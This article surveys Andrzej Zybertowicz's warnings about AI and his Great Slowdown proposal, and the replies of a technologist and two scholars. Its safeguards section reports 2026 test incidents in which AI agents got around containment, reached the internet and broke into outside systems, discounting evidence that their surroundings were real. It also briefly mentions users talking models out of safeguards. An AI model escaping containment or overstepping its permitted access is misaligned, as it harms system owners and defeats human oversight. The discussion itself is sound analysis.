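# Critics' responses to Andrzej Zybertowicz's AI warnings and moratorium proposals

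## What Zybertowicz warns of and what he wants slowed

Andrzej Zybertowicz is a Polish sociologist who has advised one prime minister and two presidents. Since 2015 he has argued that digital technology is destroying societies' ability to understand their own situation, and that people should therefore deliberately slow technological change. He calls this a technological moratorium or, in later texts, the Great Slowdown (*Wielkie Spowolnienie*). The proposal at first concerned technology in general, and artificial intelligence became prominent in it only in the 2020s. A fairly small number of Polish technologists, scholars and journalists have been responding to him for about a decade, mostly in Polish.

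### Career and offices

Zybertowicz came to sociology from history. He was born in Bydgoszcz on 30 September 1954, according to IPN's *Dane osoby z katalogu osób "rozpracowywanych"*, an entry in the Institute of National Remembrance's catalogue of people the communist security services investigated. According to CYBERSEC's *Andrzej Zybertowicz* (2017), a speaker's biography for the European Cybersecurity Forum, he joined Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń in 1977, took a doctorate in historical methodology in 1985 and a habilitation (the Polish qualification above the doctorate) in sociology in 1997, and directed the university's Institute of Sociology from 1998 to 2006.

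His government work began with the vetting commission for military intelligence, which he advised in 2006 and 2007, according to Warsaw Security Forum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, another conference biography. Both biographies list him as security adviser to Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński from July to November 2007. He advised President Lech Kaczyński on security from January 2008 and headed the energy security team in the president's chancellery in 2009–2010. Under President Andrzej Duda he was a voluntary adviser (*doradca społeczny*). Neither biography dates that appointment, but Dziennik.pl's *prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz*, a news site's running list of stories about him, identifies him as the president's adviser in items from December 2016 to September 2024.

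He also writes for the conservative weekly *Sieci*, sometimes with Katarzyna Zybertowicz. According to her staff page at the Polish Economic Institute, she is a sociologist who studies Polish enterprises.

### From neuroscience to superintelligence

The starting point is *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("The Suicide of the Enlightenment?"), a 522-page book published in Kraków in 2015. According to its subtitle, the book is about how neuroscience and new technologies devastate the human world. Magala (2016), in *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej*, lists Maciej Gurtowski, Katarzyna Tamborska, Mateusz Trawiński and Jan Waszewski as co-authors. Stylec (2016), who wrote an article under the book's influence, describes its subject as neuroscience and the ways new technologies affect human life or may come to affect it. Stylec's article discusses biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together, which probably reflects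 how AI was debated at the time.

Zybertowicz shows most clearly what he took from the book in Zybertowicz and Domarecki's *Ideologia liberalna wpadła w pułapkę utopijności*, an undated interview from after the book's publication. He argues that the Enlightenment promised that science would make the world intelligible and that technology would bring it under control, but neither happened. In his account, scientific and technical knowledge keeps remaking the world that people are trying to understand, so each new layer of it recedes like a horizon. He concludes that, in light of the book, a technological moratorium is "necessary". The term "artificial intelligence" does not occur in the interview, but he objects to algorithms that rate teachers' work. More broadly, he objects to handing thinking over to machines, which he finds contrary to the Enlightenment motto *sapere aude* ("dare to know").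 His main target, however, is the network, as the Internet of Things develops into an "Internet of Everything".

By October 2017 Zybertowicz was warning about AI by name. At the cybersecurity forum in Kraków, he said that moderately advanced systems could already do disastrous harm, and called it a myth that AI becomes dangerous only when it is self-conscious and more powerful than all human capacities, as Harris (2017) reported in *Humans must learn digital abstinence, to protect ourselves*. The remedies he offered that day were mostly personal. He said people should begin by regulating their own minds, practise "digital abstinence" daily, teach it to their children and get rid of addictive technology.

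The moratorium proposal reached a foreign audience on 19 June 2020, when the Italian daily *La Repubblica* published an interview with him under a headline addressed to supporters of the Enlightenment, to the effect that they had lost and it was now "our turn". In Dziennik.pl's summary, he proposes a moratorium on the *acceleration* of technology because the world is racing like a car on a winding road and has to stop. The comparison does not quite fit the proposal, since a car that stops accelerating is still moving. He did not settle the point until two years later, when he chose slowing over stopping.

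At a debate in Łódź that same year he put the matter in terms of knowledge. People live in a trap of ignorance, he argued according to Instytut Nowej Europy's *Notatka z II Forum Geopolitycznego w Lodzi* (2020), and the only parachute is a conservative outlook that relies on tested institutions and solutions. (In later texts he counts Christianity among them.)

*Cyber kontra real* ("Cyber versus Real", 2022) is a book-length interview. Teologia Polityczna's notice of the book, *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce*, bills it as a clash between Zybertowicz, a techno-sceptic, and the sociologist Jarema Piekutowski, a moderate enthusiast. In it, Zybertowicz makes full use of two of his regular terms, "infosphere" and "techno-enthusiasm". The infosphere is the whole environment of information in which people form their beliefs, and he holds that digital media have poisoned it. He calls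 uncritical trust in technical progress techno-enthusiasm. In *Wojna, której nie widać?*, a review of the book, the media scholar Rosińska (2023) quotes him calling techno-enthusiasm the most dangerous ideology in today's world, because it feeds stories that undercut any sober discussion of where technology is going.

In 2024 Zybertowicz devoted a whole book to AI, *AI Eksploracja* ("AI Exploration"), in which he answers questions from Katarzyna Zybertowicz. Banach (2025) quotes it at some length in *Etyka biznesu wobec rozwoju nowoczesnych technologii*. The book defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field, including creativity and general wisdom, and that can keep learning and developing by itself. It treats this as still a theoretical idea. Zybertowicz makes his 2017 point again with much higher stakes, writing that even if AI never reaches that level,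 it will probably turn out to be the most powerful technology people have ever made, more powerful than nuclear weapons. Anyone who counts weapons of mass destruction as a global existential risk should therefore, he argues, count AI as one all the more.

His most recent texts extend both his warnings about AI and his older criticism of the internet. *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii*, an essay by Zybertowicz whose scenarios open in 2025, raises the possibility that uncontrolled AI could completely eliminate humanity. Zybertowicz (2026), in *Wszyscy głupi jesteśmy!*, a *Sieci* column of 6 September, opens with his old complaint that the more fragmented information people absorb from the internet, the less they understand. The column argues that social media started the damage and AI is continuing it. Three weeks later, Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz (2026), in *Cyfrowa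 dżuma* ("Digital Plague"), named a technological race without sufficient safeguards as the greatest threat and compared a possible AI shock to the Black Death. He has added AI to his earlier targets while dropping few of them.

### How the argument runs

Although Zybertowicz's targets change, his underlying argument is that technology changes faster than people can work out what it is doing to them. He attributes this partly to the division of labour among engineers, who work on narrow problems with what he calls tunnel thinking and do not see how their solutions combine in society. The other reason he gives is complexity. In a passage of *Cyber kontra real* that Rosińska quotes, he maintains that the complexity of the world now exceeds both the grasp of individual minds and the capacity of human cognitive systems to regulate anything. He compares society to a body, in which memory, the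 hardness of bones and resistance to lack of sleep all stay within certain limits. If human enhancement shifts those limits, many other processes fall out of step. He therefore concludes that development can no longer go ahead in too many fields at once.

Zybertowicz's case for a moratorium depends less on the speed of change than on his claim that societies have lost the ability to notice the damage it does. They absorbed earlier dangerous inventions by noticing the damage and correcting course. He attributes the loss to commercial incentives. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Google earn more the longer people look at the screen, so their algorithms favour brutal and exciting messages over calm ones. As a result, he argues, polarisation grows, attention shrinks, and people who meet less often become worse at reading one another's emotions. In the essay on the twenty-first century, he calls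 the cognitive damage the most important kind because a society that makes errors in diagnosis cannot solve its other problems either. He considers the digital revolution the first great upheaval in history that actively hinders people from recognising its nature. He allows that a few individuals can still sketch a diagnosis, but says institutions have lost the ability.

His example in the 2022 book is the war in Ukraine. He holds that a "structurally poisoned" infosphere kept the West from seeing the situation clearly before the Russian invasion, and kept those who did see it from building agreement with others. At a public lecture in Skierniewice on 12 March 2025, which Wójcik-Brzezińska (2025) covered in *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach*, he extended the argument to science. He pointed to research on the falling number of breakthrough discoveries and blamed information overload and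 a system that rewards scholars for publishing a lot. He told the local paper that the digital revolution as a whole has done human civilisation more harm than good. He does not measure the effect of digital media in these examples or separate it from other possible causes of a war or a slump in science.

Zybertowicz uses techno-enthusiasm to explain why so few people object and why the damage goes unexamined. In *AI Eksploracja* he defines it more mildly than before, as an attitude of far-reaching and usually unreflective consent to each new technology as a tool of progress. In *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?*, a reply to one of his talks, Michalewski (2024) reports him accusing techno-enthusiasts of laying a smokescreen that keeps humanity from calmly inspecting the state of its civilisation. Michalewski is an opponent and says he reproduces Zybertowicz's statements "more or less accurately",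 so the wording deserves little weight, but the substance agrees with Zybertowicz's books.

Zybertowicz argues that AI makes the world harder to understand because advanced models acquire abilities that nobody designed into them, which is known as emergence. In a passage that Banach quotes, he complains that many researchers are too excited by their discoveries to see the dangers growing with the complexity of their models. Attackers could also exploit these abilities before the builders knew of them. In the talk that Michalewski answered, Zybertowicz called AI systems black boxes, meaning that no one can trace their operations in detail, and described AI as a systemic risk, meaning a danger to a whole civilisation. He added that at least 10% of researchers see a serious risk of AI eliminating humanity, and that no aircraft maker would release a plane with a 10% risk of catastrophe.

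Zybertowicz also warns that AI worsens the decay of the infosphere. He considers digital authoritarianism the most likely scenario for this century, at about 60%. In this scenario, algorithms predict and steer behaviour under the name of personalisation, technological booms alternate with regional collapses, and by the end nobody knows whether oligarchs or rival AI models are in charge. He gives a painful path towards human well-being about 3%. He declines to give a figure for the destruction or thorough dehumanisation of humanity by uncontrolled AI, saying only that it looks much more likely than the good outcome. If these three scenarios are the only possibilities, his other two figures leave about 37% for it.

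He calls these numbers subjective. In Skierniewice he had put the chance of getting through the present phase of AI without catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, one-thirtieth of the 3%. The two figures may measure different things, because even the good scenario in the essay includes shocks that kill millions, which would hardly count as getting through without catastrophe. He shows no calculation for either figure.

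### What the moratorium would cover, and who would impose it

These premises call for a broad slowdown, because if the trouble is too much change in too many fields, a pause in AI alone would leave most of it in place. In the interview with Domarecki, Zybertowicz accordingly aims to slow social change as such. He maintains that innovation must stop being an idol because it often tears apart values and social bonds. He wants to slow the spread of the network and the digitisation of everything that comes to hand. He also wants institutions and whole zones of activity that stay off the network by design, supported by a fashion for offline living modelled on the slow-life movement. Sturdy enclaves of this kind would cushion the rest of society against the effects of automation and digitisation. The enclaves, at least, would need no world authority, so a school or a parish could start one right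 away.

In *Cyber kontra real*, Zybertowicz calls the moratorium the Great Slowdown and pairs it with two other measures: filters on the poisoned infosphere and restraint on the unbridled, colliding waves of innovation. He holds that without all three, nothing will stop the twilight of liberal democracy. Rosińska explains that he would let development continue within technologically conservative limits, which would stay unchanged at least for a period of renewal. The slowdown is meant to give humanity time to find out what is happening to the world. Apart from his warning about human enhancement, he does not specify in the passages she quotes which technologies would fall within the limits.

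He is vaguest about who would carry out the slowdown. In the Domarecki interview he names no authority. He came closest in Skierniewice, where he called for an institution on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency and appealed to Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who has called for something similar. But the atomic agency inspects nuclear facilities and promotes civilian nuclear power, and it has no mandate to slow nuclear technology down. A copy of it for AI would supervise the technology and might well not slow it down. It would also cover only AI, whereas the Great Slowdown is supposed to reach much further.

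The essay on the twenty-first century contains a few more hints in its imagined history. In its hopeful scenario, courts in the European Union and the United States break the monopoly of the big technology companies, rival states sign a United Nations treaty on AI ethics in 2035, and regulators ban personalised echo chambers, though a recession results. Zybertowicz does not present this as a programme. He expects governments to act only after a catastrophe forces them to, and he admits in the same essay that he does not know how anyone could halt the present digital arms race.

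Zybertowicz wants the slowdown to last until people can again understand what is going on around them. He sets no number of years and does not say who would judge when that condition had been met.

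## The technologist's objection: slowing AI would cost more than it saves

In 2024 Maciej Michalewski, chief executive of the recruitment-software company Element, published a point-by-point answer to Zybertowicz's talk *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?*. He was reluctant to watch it because he had already heard plenty of pessimistic visions, but members of Horyzont AI, an online community of people who use and build AI tools, persuaded him. Michalewski, who openly calls himself a techno-optimist, has a commercial interest in the outcome because his company sells automation. Its website now advertises a redesign in which AI agents made 181 of 182 code changes. This interest is a reason to check his premises, though it does not make them false.

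By 6 June 2024 Zybertowicz had answered on X and Michalewski had replied again. Michalewski links to that thread but doesn't reproduce it, so Zybertowicz's side of the dispute has to come from statements he made to other audiences, mostly later.

### The cost of delay

Michalewski's main argument is that slowing AI postpones cures for people who are dying now. He considers technology the chief cause of growing human well-being, measured, for example, by life expectancy, and he expects AI to speed up this progress. He says bluntly that techno-pessimism means looking a child with cancer in the eyes and saying that "we are not doing everything we can to help you".

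He writes that development should be as fast as possible and also safe. He rejects having no supervision at all, but wants as little as possible. He admits that people understand words like "safety" and "speed" differently, and does not say how much supervision he considers necessary.

The harm Michalewski points to is real, but it has to be weighed against whatever danger a slowdown would remove. Suppose that slowing AI for a year delayed discoveries that would have saved 8 million people (an invented figure, to keep the arithmetic easy). Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the slowdown would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. To show that slowing AI does more harm than good, Michalewski would have to show that the reduction is smaller than that. He calls the pessimists' vision the less probable one, but he also holds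 that nobody can calculate the probability of AI destroying humanity, so he cannot be very confident about a tenth of a percentage point. Zybertowicz is no better placed to show the opposite, since he does not estimate how much danger his slowdown would remove.

The objection is stronger against the Great Slowdown than against a pause in AI alone. The Great Slowdown would limit all technology with no end date, so medicine would slow down along with chatbots and the losses would grow every year. In the Skierniewice interview with Wójcik-Brzezińska, Zybertowicz granted that AI has good uses, such as medical diagnosis and more efficient power transmission, and said that the risk of losing control grows exponentially once AI exceeds human cognitive abilities. That suggests a compromise in which narrow medical tools go ahead and only the most powerful general systems wait. It would meet much of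 Michalewski's complaint, but Zybertowicz did not propose it there. Instead, he disputed the objection's premise, saying that AI is technological progress because it lets people do new things, but not progress for civilisation. Life expectancy does not settle that disagreement, since sanitation and vaccines raised it long before neural networks existed.

AI researchers also disagree about speed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Among those who said what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, about 35% chose a slower pace, 38% chose a faster one, and the rest preferred the current speed. Only 4.8% chose "much slower", the answer closest to Zybertowicz's, while 15.6% chose "much faster", the closest to Michalewski's "as fast as humanly possible".

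Events have supported one part of Michalewski's argument. He wrote in 2024 that scientific discoveries by AI were only a matter of time. In March 2025 Zybertowicz could still say that no AI model had made a scientific discovery on its own. Rotkiewicz (2026) reports in *Zabije nas AI?* that by late November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found together with the company's model Claude. AI can evidently speed up discovery in mathematics. It is less clear what this means for the child with cancer, because a new drug, unlike a proof, has to go through trials, and better AI cannot shorten the years it takes to see whether patients survive.

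The proof also does not settle a related dispute about understanding. Zybertowicz had said in the talk that AI reverses the Enlightenment's aim of understanding the world, and Michalewski replied that a superintelligence would give humanity a much better chance of understanding it. The two men mean different things by understanding. In his column of 6 September 2026, Zybertowicz is concerned with what the internet has done, and AI is now doing, to people's grasp of the world and of themselves. He sets aside the ancient kind of ignorance, in which every law of nature that people discover reveals further mysteries. A correct proof does not improve people's grasp of the world until they understand it, and Michalewski does not explain how they will keep up with a mind that exceeds theirs.

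### The 10% figure

Michalewski objects that Zybertowicz's comparison of AI with an aircraft that has a 10% risk of catastrophe only works if somebody has calculated the 10% for AI. He writes that nobody knows who did so or how, and he doubts that anyone could. He has noticed a real confusion, because Zybertowicz started from the share of researchers who see a serious risk and ended with the probability of a disaster. If one researcher in ten is worried, it does not follow that the danger is one in ten.

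Michalewski gives no source for the figure. The most likely one is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) or the 2023 rerun, because both kinds of percentage appear there together. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. The survey asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance, with a median of 5%. If this is the source, the talk (or Michalewski's paraphrase of it) greatly understated the share of worried researchers, giving a tenth instead of nearly half.

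The share was 38% for the same question in 2023, and between 41% and 51% for three questions directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment. But the answers shift with the wording. In 2022 the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI and 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, because different random groups answered the two questions, or that a more specific story may feel more plausible. The 2023 survey produced the same two medians, with 1,321 and 661 respondents, which makes noise the weaker explanation.

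The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the broader question. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Researchers know the technology better, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that they have no known skill at forecasting, and another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

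Michalewski is right that the 10% is not a calculation, since it summarises the guesses of informed people. But the comparison with aircraft still holds, because a manufacturer who told the regulator that the risk of a crash was incalculable would not get permission to fly either. The comparison doesn't need a figure, only the rule that whoever releases a dangerous product must first show that it is safe enough. Michalewski would have to explain why AI should be exempt from that rule, and the only reason he could offer is the harm that delay would do.

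Zybertowicz has since made the objection easier to make. In his essay on the twenty-first century, he partly agrees with Michalewski, writing that nobody can at present rationally estimate the probability of AI destroying or dehumanising humanity. Yet in Skierniewice he put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, "according to my estimates". Michalewski's question about who calculated the number, and how, is much harder to answer for this figure than for a survey result.

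### Black boxes, microbes and old dangers

When Zybertowicz complains that AI systems are black boxes, Michalewski answers that human brains are black boxes too. He adds that an intelligence can be safe or dangerous whether or not it is transparent, and that AI may help scientists understand both brains and neural networks. These points are true, but people have long experience with one another's brains, and have created courts and audits because they cannot look inside them. They have no such experience with a machine more intelligent than themselves. An opaque system may well be safe, but its builders have to judge it by its behaviour in tests, and it may behave differently elsewhere.

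About 69% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise people, which is close to Zybertowicz's worry about abilities that nobody designed. Michalewski's hope that people will come to understand how AI systems work is not unreasonable, but it may take a while. Only 20% of 912 respondents gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and the median answer to a similar question about 2043 was an even chance. If development goes as fast as Michalewski wants, powerful systems could arrive well before anyone understands them.

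The opacity of AI models also weakens his reply to the charge that techno-enthusiasts lay a smokescreen. He writes that nobody is stopping Zybertowicz from examining anything, and that Meta and X have released models that anyone can download. But these models are still black boxes, and a copy of one is not much help in examining the condition of our civilisation, which is what Zybertowicz wanted people to do.

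Michalewski's reply about copying is more successful. Zybertowicz claimed that no technology except AI can replicate itself, and Michalewski points to the viruses, bacteria and fungi that laboratories cultivate. He then stretches the word "technology" by applying it to all life, as something that evolution developed, but a virus in a laboratory is enough to refute the claim. However, laboratories keep dangerous microbes under strict containment because they multiply, and Michalewski himself cites these "maximum safety measures" with approval. If AI resembles a pathogen in this respect, it seems to need more than minimal oversight.

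According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz was asked twice at the talk why he was so pessimistic about AI when humanity manages to control biological weapons, and both times he talked about chemical weapons, which are easier to control because a gas does not multiply.

In several other replies, Michalewski argues in effect that the danger is old. He answers Zybertowicz's prediction of a world of conflicts by saying that people have always fought, whether with stones or drones. When Zybertowicz quotes Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, on the digital revolution turning the individual into a set of numbers, Michalewski replies that rulers were already doing that on clay tablets. He says AI may carry systemic risk, but so do virology, nuclear physics, finance and above all politics, and people have always found ways to keep such risks from annihilating humanity.

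Michalewski's list of old dangers does show that Zybertowicz needs more than the label "systemic risk" to single out AI. But the list is weak evidence that humanity will survive AI, because any living observer would find an unbroken record of survival, however narrow the escapes. Survival is also a low standard, since humanity survived the Black Death, which killed a third of the people between India and Iceland according to the historian Barbara Tuchman. Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz take their comparison with the plague from her, and they stress that AI, unlike the plague, is made by people. If Zybertowicz is right in his essay that AI may become the greatest multiplier of other threats, the old dangers on Michalewski's list will also become harder to survive.

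Michalewski's reply about the infosphere matters more, because Zybertowicz's case for a moratorium rests on the claim that societies can no longer notice and correct their mistakes. Michalewski answers that the Church, Hitler and Stalin poisoned people's information far more thoroughly and killed those who tried to correct it, whereas free speech now guarantees that corrections can quickly neutralise harmful information. The historical comparison is fair, but the guarantee is doubtful. If algorithms favour exciting messages over calm ones, as Zybertowicz argues, most people who believed a falsehood may never see the correction. Michalewski does not address this. More researchers also share Zybertowicz's concern about information than his concern about extinction. Of 1,345 who rated AI dangers in 2023, 86% found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said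 the same of the manipulation of public opinion.

### Would a superintelligence protect life?

Michalewski also gives a positive reason to expect AI to be benign. He argues that people, the most intelligent species, have exterminated relatively few others, mostly through thoughtlessness. Nearly all of humanity now accepts that the diversity of life deserves protection, and a higher intelligence should understand this even better. AI would also have its own motive to protect it, because information is its only "nourishment" and a diverse world produces more information than a uniform one. He concludes that an AI independent of humans would naturally need to help life flourish in all its forms.

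The weak point in Michalewski's argument is the word "nourishment". A model trained on data won't necessarily want more data as a hungry animal wants food. Animals evolved hunger, whereas what a model pursues depends on how its developers trained it, and Michalewski gives no reason to expect an appetite for variety. Even if a model had one, information is not the same as life. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, a string of random digits carries more information per symbol than a page of prose, so a machine that craved information in this sense could satisfy itself with noise. People have also wiped out other species without meaning to, and a more intelligent machine might do the same to people.

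He offers dogs as a further example of a higher intelligence caring for a lower one. Zybertowicz could accept the example without being reassured, because the life of a well-kept dog is close to what he fears. In the darkest scenario of his essay, AI puts people into "mental reserves" so that they do not get in the way of its development. He writes that he is perhaps less worried about the human world ending than about it changing so deeply that it loses all human flavour.

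### Oxygen and the record on safeguards

In the talk Zybertowicz imagined an AI that has to reduce the maintenance costs of its own infrastructure. It removes oxygen from the atmosphere to slow corrosion, which ends civilisation. Michalewski calls this absurd because it assumes people would build such a system without the safeguards they always add to risky technologies.

The example is far-fetched as a forecast, but the reasoning behind it is well known in AI research. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents about a version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that when a machine's objective mentions only some of the variables that describe the world, the machine will often push the others to extreme values if that helps it meet the objective. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible even though the machine did exactly what they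 asked. In Zybertowicz's example, the objective covers maintenance costs but leaves out the oxygen in the air. It is easy to add a rule protecting oxygen, but harder to remember everything else that needs one. Of the respondents, 58% thought Russell's argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. His argument is one response to Michalewski's complaint that the researchers gave no arguments for their fears.

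His historical examples of safeguards do not help him much. He recalls that the Manhattan Project scientists analysed the dangers of a nuclear test and judged them acceptable, but he says nobody can make such an analysis for AI. He admits that virus laboratories have had failures, which he attributes to imperfect safeguards rather than indifference to risk. With chemical weapons, the safeguard was to stop using the technology, which is closer to Zybertowicz's remedy than to his own. He trusts that the instinct of self-preservation makes people more careful as danger grows, but he also says that centuries of war have taught them nothing.

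In 2026, AI companies' own tests challenged his confidence in safeguards more seriously. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got around the restrictions of an internal cybersecurity test and reached the internet. They broke into parts of the company's infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcin Marciniak, a dean at the University of Gdańsk, recounts the case in the 21 September naTemat.pl interview *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*. OpenAI had run the test with reduced protections, and the agents stopped only after its monitoring systems detected them and its security team stepped in.

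That same month, Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it did find that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is a small, real instance of the behaviour exaggerated in the oxygen example.

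Michalewski is right that people build safeguards. These companies had them, and nobody lost control permanently. But his argument holds only if the safeguards are adequate, and a configuration error was enough to defeat some of them. Imperfect safeguards are tolerable as long as people can recover from each failure, as they did in these cases, but Zybertowicz is warning about systems so powerful that people could not recover.

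In the same interview, Marciniak, who was not answering Zybertowicz, observes that warnings about AI tend to appear just as a company announces a new model, and he suspects they may be partly marketing. He does not deny that the models can be dangerous but advises against taking the darkest visions too literally.

Other Polish reports from that autumn are less reassuring. In an interview with Czarnecka (2026) for *Czy AI nas zabije?*, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski says that people can already use AI models quite effectively to attack computer systems, and that users can get around some models' safeguards against this through conversation. A week later, Bendyk (2026), in *Sztuczna apokalipsa*, wrote of almost daily reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control and breaking into other systems.

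Zybertowicz described the young engineers at DeepMind as people playing with matches in a powder magazine. Michalewski largely accepts the description, saying that such people push the world's problems aside while they work and that thinking about catastrophes is not their role. He wants them to have the greatest possible freedom and leaves responsibility for prevention to company management and governments. But Rotkiewicz reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now admit they will soon be unable to control their models. If they are right, the companies cannot do their share of the prevention, and governments would have to do much more than the minimum Michalewski is willing to allow.

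## Could a moratorium work? The scholars' reviews

Governments can take on that work only if somebody can tell them what to slow down and how. Two scholars looked for an answer in Zybertowicz's books. Both share much of his alarm, so techno-optimism doesn't explain their doubts. Sławomir Magala, a professor of intercultural management and organisation theory, reviewed the 2015 book. He discloses that he and Zybertowicz attended the same doctoral classes at the university in Poznań, where the historian Jerzy Topolski supervised Zybertowicz and the philosopher Leszek Nowak supervised Magala. Klaudia Rosińska, who reviewed *Cyber kontra real*, is also an expert on countering disinformation at NASK, a state research institute.

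### What to slow, and on what evidence

Magala begins with the British science populariser Matt Ridley's comparison of a Stone Age hand tool and a computer mouse. They are similar in size and shape because both have to fit a human hand. People made the stone tool in almost the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, from whatever stone was nearby. The mouse changes every few years, and millions of people worldwide help make it, though none of them knows how to make one from start to finish. Ridley is delighted by this because it means strangers can cooperate successfully without anyone overseeing the whole.

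Zybertowicz grants, citing Alfred North Whitehead and Friedrich Hayek, that civilisation advances because people can rely on routines instead of working everything out for themselves. But he worries that automatic processes are pushing out ones that people used to control consciously. Magala thinks the book's argument gains force at this point, and he places Zybertowicz among critics such as Evgeny Morozov who ask whether anyone is in control.

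The mouse example is awkward for a moratorium, whichever lesson one draws from it. If nobody understands the whole process, nobody can slow it down except crudely, by cutting off something that all the makers need. A planned slowdown would require the overview that Zybertowicz says people have lost.

Zybertowicz's use of Hayek makes a moratorium harder to defend. The book repeats Hayek's warning that attempts to build whole new social orders, here with the help of new technologies, must have dangerous unintended side effects. A worldwide slowdown of innovation looks like a social order of that kind. Magala comes close to this problem when he describes the book's last paragraph as a dream of proactive social engineering, perhaps the most sweeping in Polish sociology since the work of Adam Podgórecki, but he doesn't criticise Zybertowicz for it. Zybertowicz could reply that leaving something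 unbuilt is safer than building it. That is a fair defence of banning a new technique, but it works less well for taking existing institutions off the network or filtering an infosphere that billions of people already use.

Magala is least convinced by the chapters on neuroscience. He accepts that the field is spreading, and mentions an economist he knows in Rotterdam who took a medical degree in middle age and now publishes on genetic peculiarities in the brains of the most successful salespeople. But Zybertowicz and his co-author Jan Waszewski go much further, claiming that neuromarketing could lead to the genetic programming of artificial needs, and that satisfying those needs could secure control over large populations. According to Magala, they support this mainly with arguments about human solidarity extending to some animals and about the value of moral traditions, neither of which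 shows that such control is possible. Another co-author, Maciej Gurtowski, offers no proof either, and advises sociologists to accept the advance of cognitive science and make use of it. Magala suspects that Zybertowicz noticed this weakness and therefore turned to automation and the digital revolution, where the book has better arguments for restoring human control, even if that control took the form of a brake.

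Magala complains that the book says too little about large databases and search engines, especially Google's profiling, which in his view divides populations into gated estates. An investor who searches the web finds a world made of shares to buy, and a football fan finds one made of matches and supporters' clubs. Waszewski's chapter on surveillance fills part of this gap, he says. The omission affects the remedy as well as the diagnosis, because profiling is a particular practice of particular companies, and a regulator could restrict it without slowing down anything else. If Zybertowicz documented harms of this sort better, he would have less need of a general moratorium to deal with them.

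The book contains the beginnings of a narrower programme. It raises the question of whether there are kinds of thinking, or of dealings between people, that nobody should be allowed to automate because they are the core of being human. Magala calls this question very important. A list of such things would tell legislators where to intervene, without restricting inventions like the computer mouse. Magala promises an answer but moves on to Zybertowicz's account of the threats without suggesting anything for the list.

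Legislators would also need a justification. Stylec (2016), in *Neuronauka w perspektywie filozofii techniki i filozofii polityki*, says the main question for political philosophy is what moral reasons there are for limiting neuroscience by political means, and she leaves it open. She considers the 2015 book's pessimism debatable but its fears "not baseless". She also observes that genetically modified food provokes far more emotion than biotechnology applied to the human body and mind, although she rates the food's potential health risks as comparable to those of conventional food. A government guided by public alarm might well restrict modified crops first. Stylec cites a more modest approach by Paweł Szewczyk, a writer on nanotechnology, who wants analysts to weigh the benefits and dangers of specific products instead of the idea behind them. Regulators already assess medicines this way.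 The approach would not satisfy Zybertowicz, who objects to the combined effect of all the products.

Magala's closing verdict is warm, but it concerns the task that the book's last sentence sets for sociologists, which is to study how the social game works so as to save what is human in the world. He calls this task ambitious and "not mad", and considers it feasible, though "not at once" and perhaps only through an unusual combination of a political party, a social movement and a school of research. He says less about the moratorium. He reports that the Toruń sociologists see slowing scientific and technological development as the logical conclusion of their diagnosis, and that they regard democratic co-government as the only tool that can stop business and political interests from using electronic networks to monopolise power. But the same book suggests that the heart of democracy's crisis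 may be the people's inability to control elites. If so, Zybertowicz is relying on a tool he believes to be broken, a problem Magala does not address.

### Who would do the slowing

Rosińska addresses the remedy more directly. She calls the idea of slowing down "radically rational", but she thinks the picture of how it would come about, under whose control and with whose acceptance, is fanciful.

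She sees a small chance that the great powers will agree to bring order to cyberspace, and thinks a social consensus is possible with enough work on public awareness. The greatest obstacle she sees is space technology, which the book hardly mentions. Her examples are Elon Musk's obsession with mass space transport, the fight for dominance on the Moon and the use of lunar energy to develop the Earth's orbit. She also lists attempts to create artificial wombs, though these are not a space technology.

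Rosińska doesn't explain why space should be harder to restrain than anything else. Presumably a state that expects a rival to take the Moon will not tell its own engineers to slow down. But that reasoning applies more strongly to AI, which is already useful to armies and businesses, unlike lunar energy. Her remark about India seems more important. She thinks the book gives India too little attention compared with China, since India will probably be the dominant society within a few generations, including in technology. People who discuss a slowdown usually imagine a bargain between the United States and China. If she is right about India, their bargain would not last unless other countries joined it.

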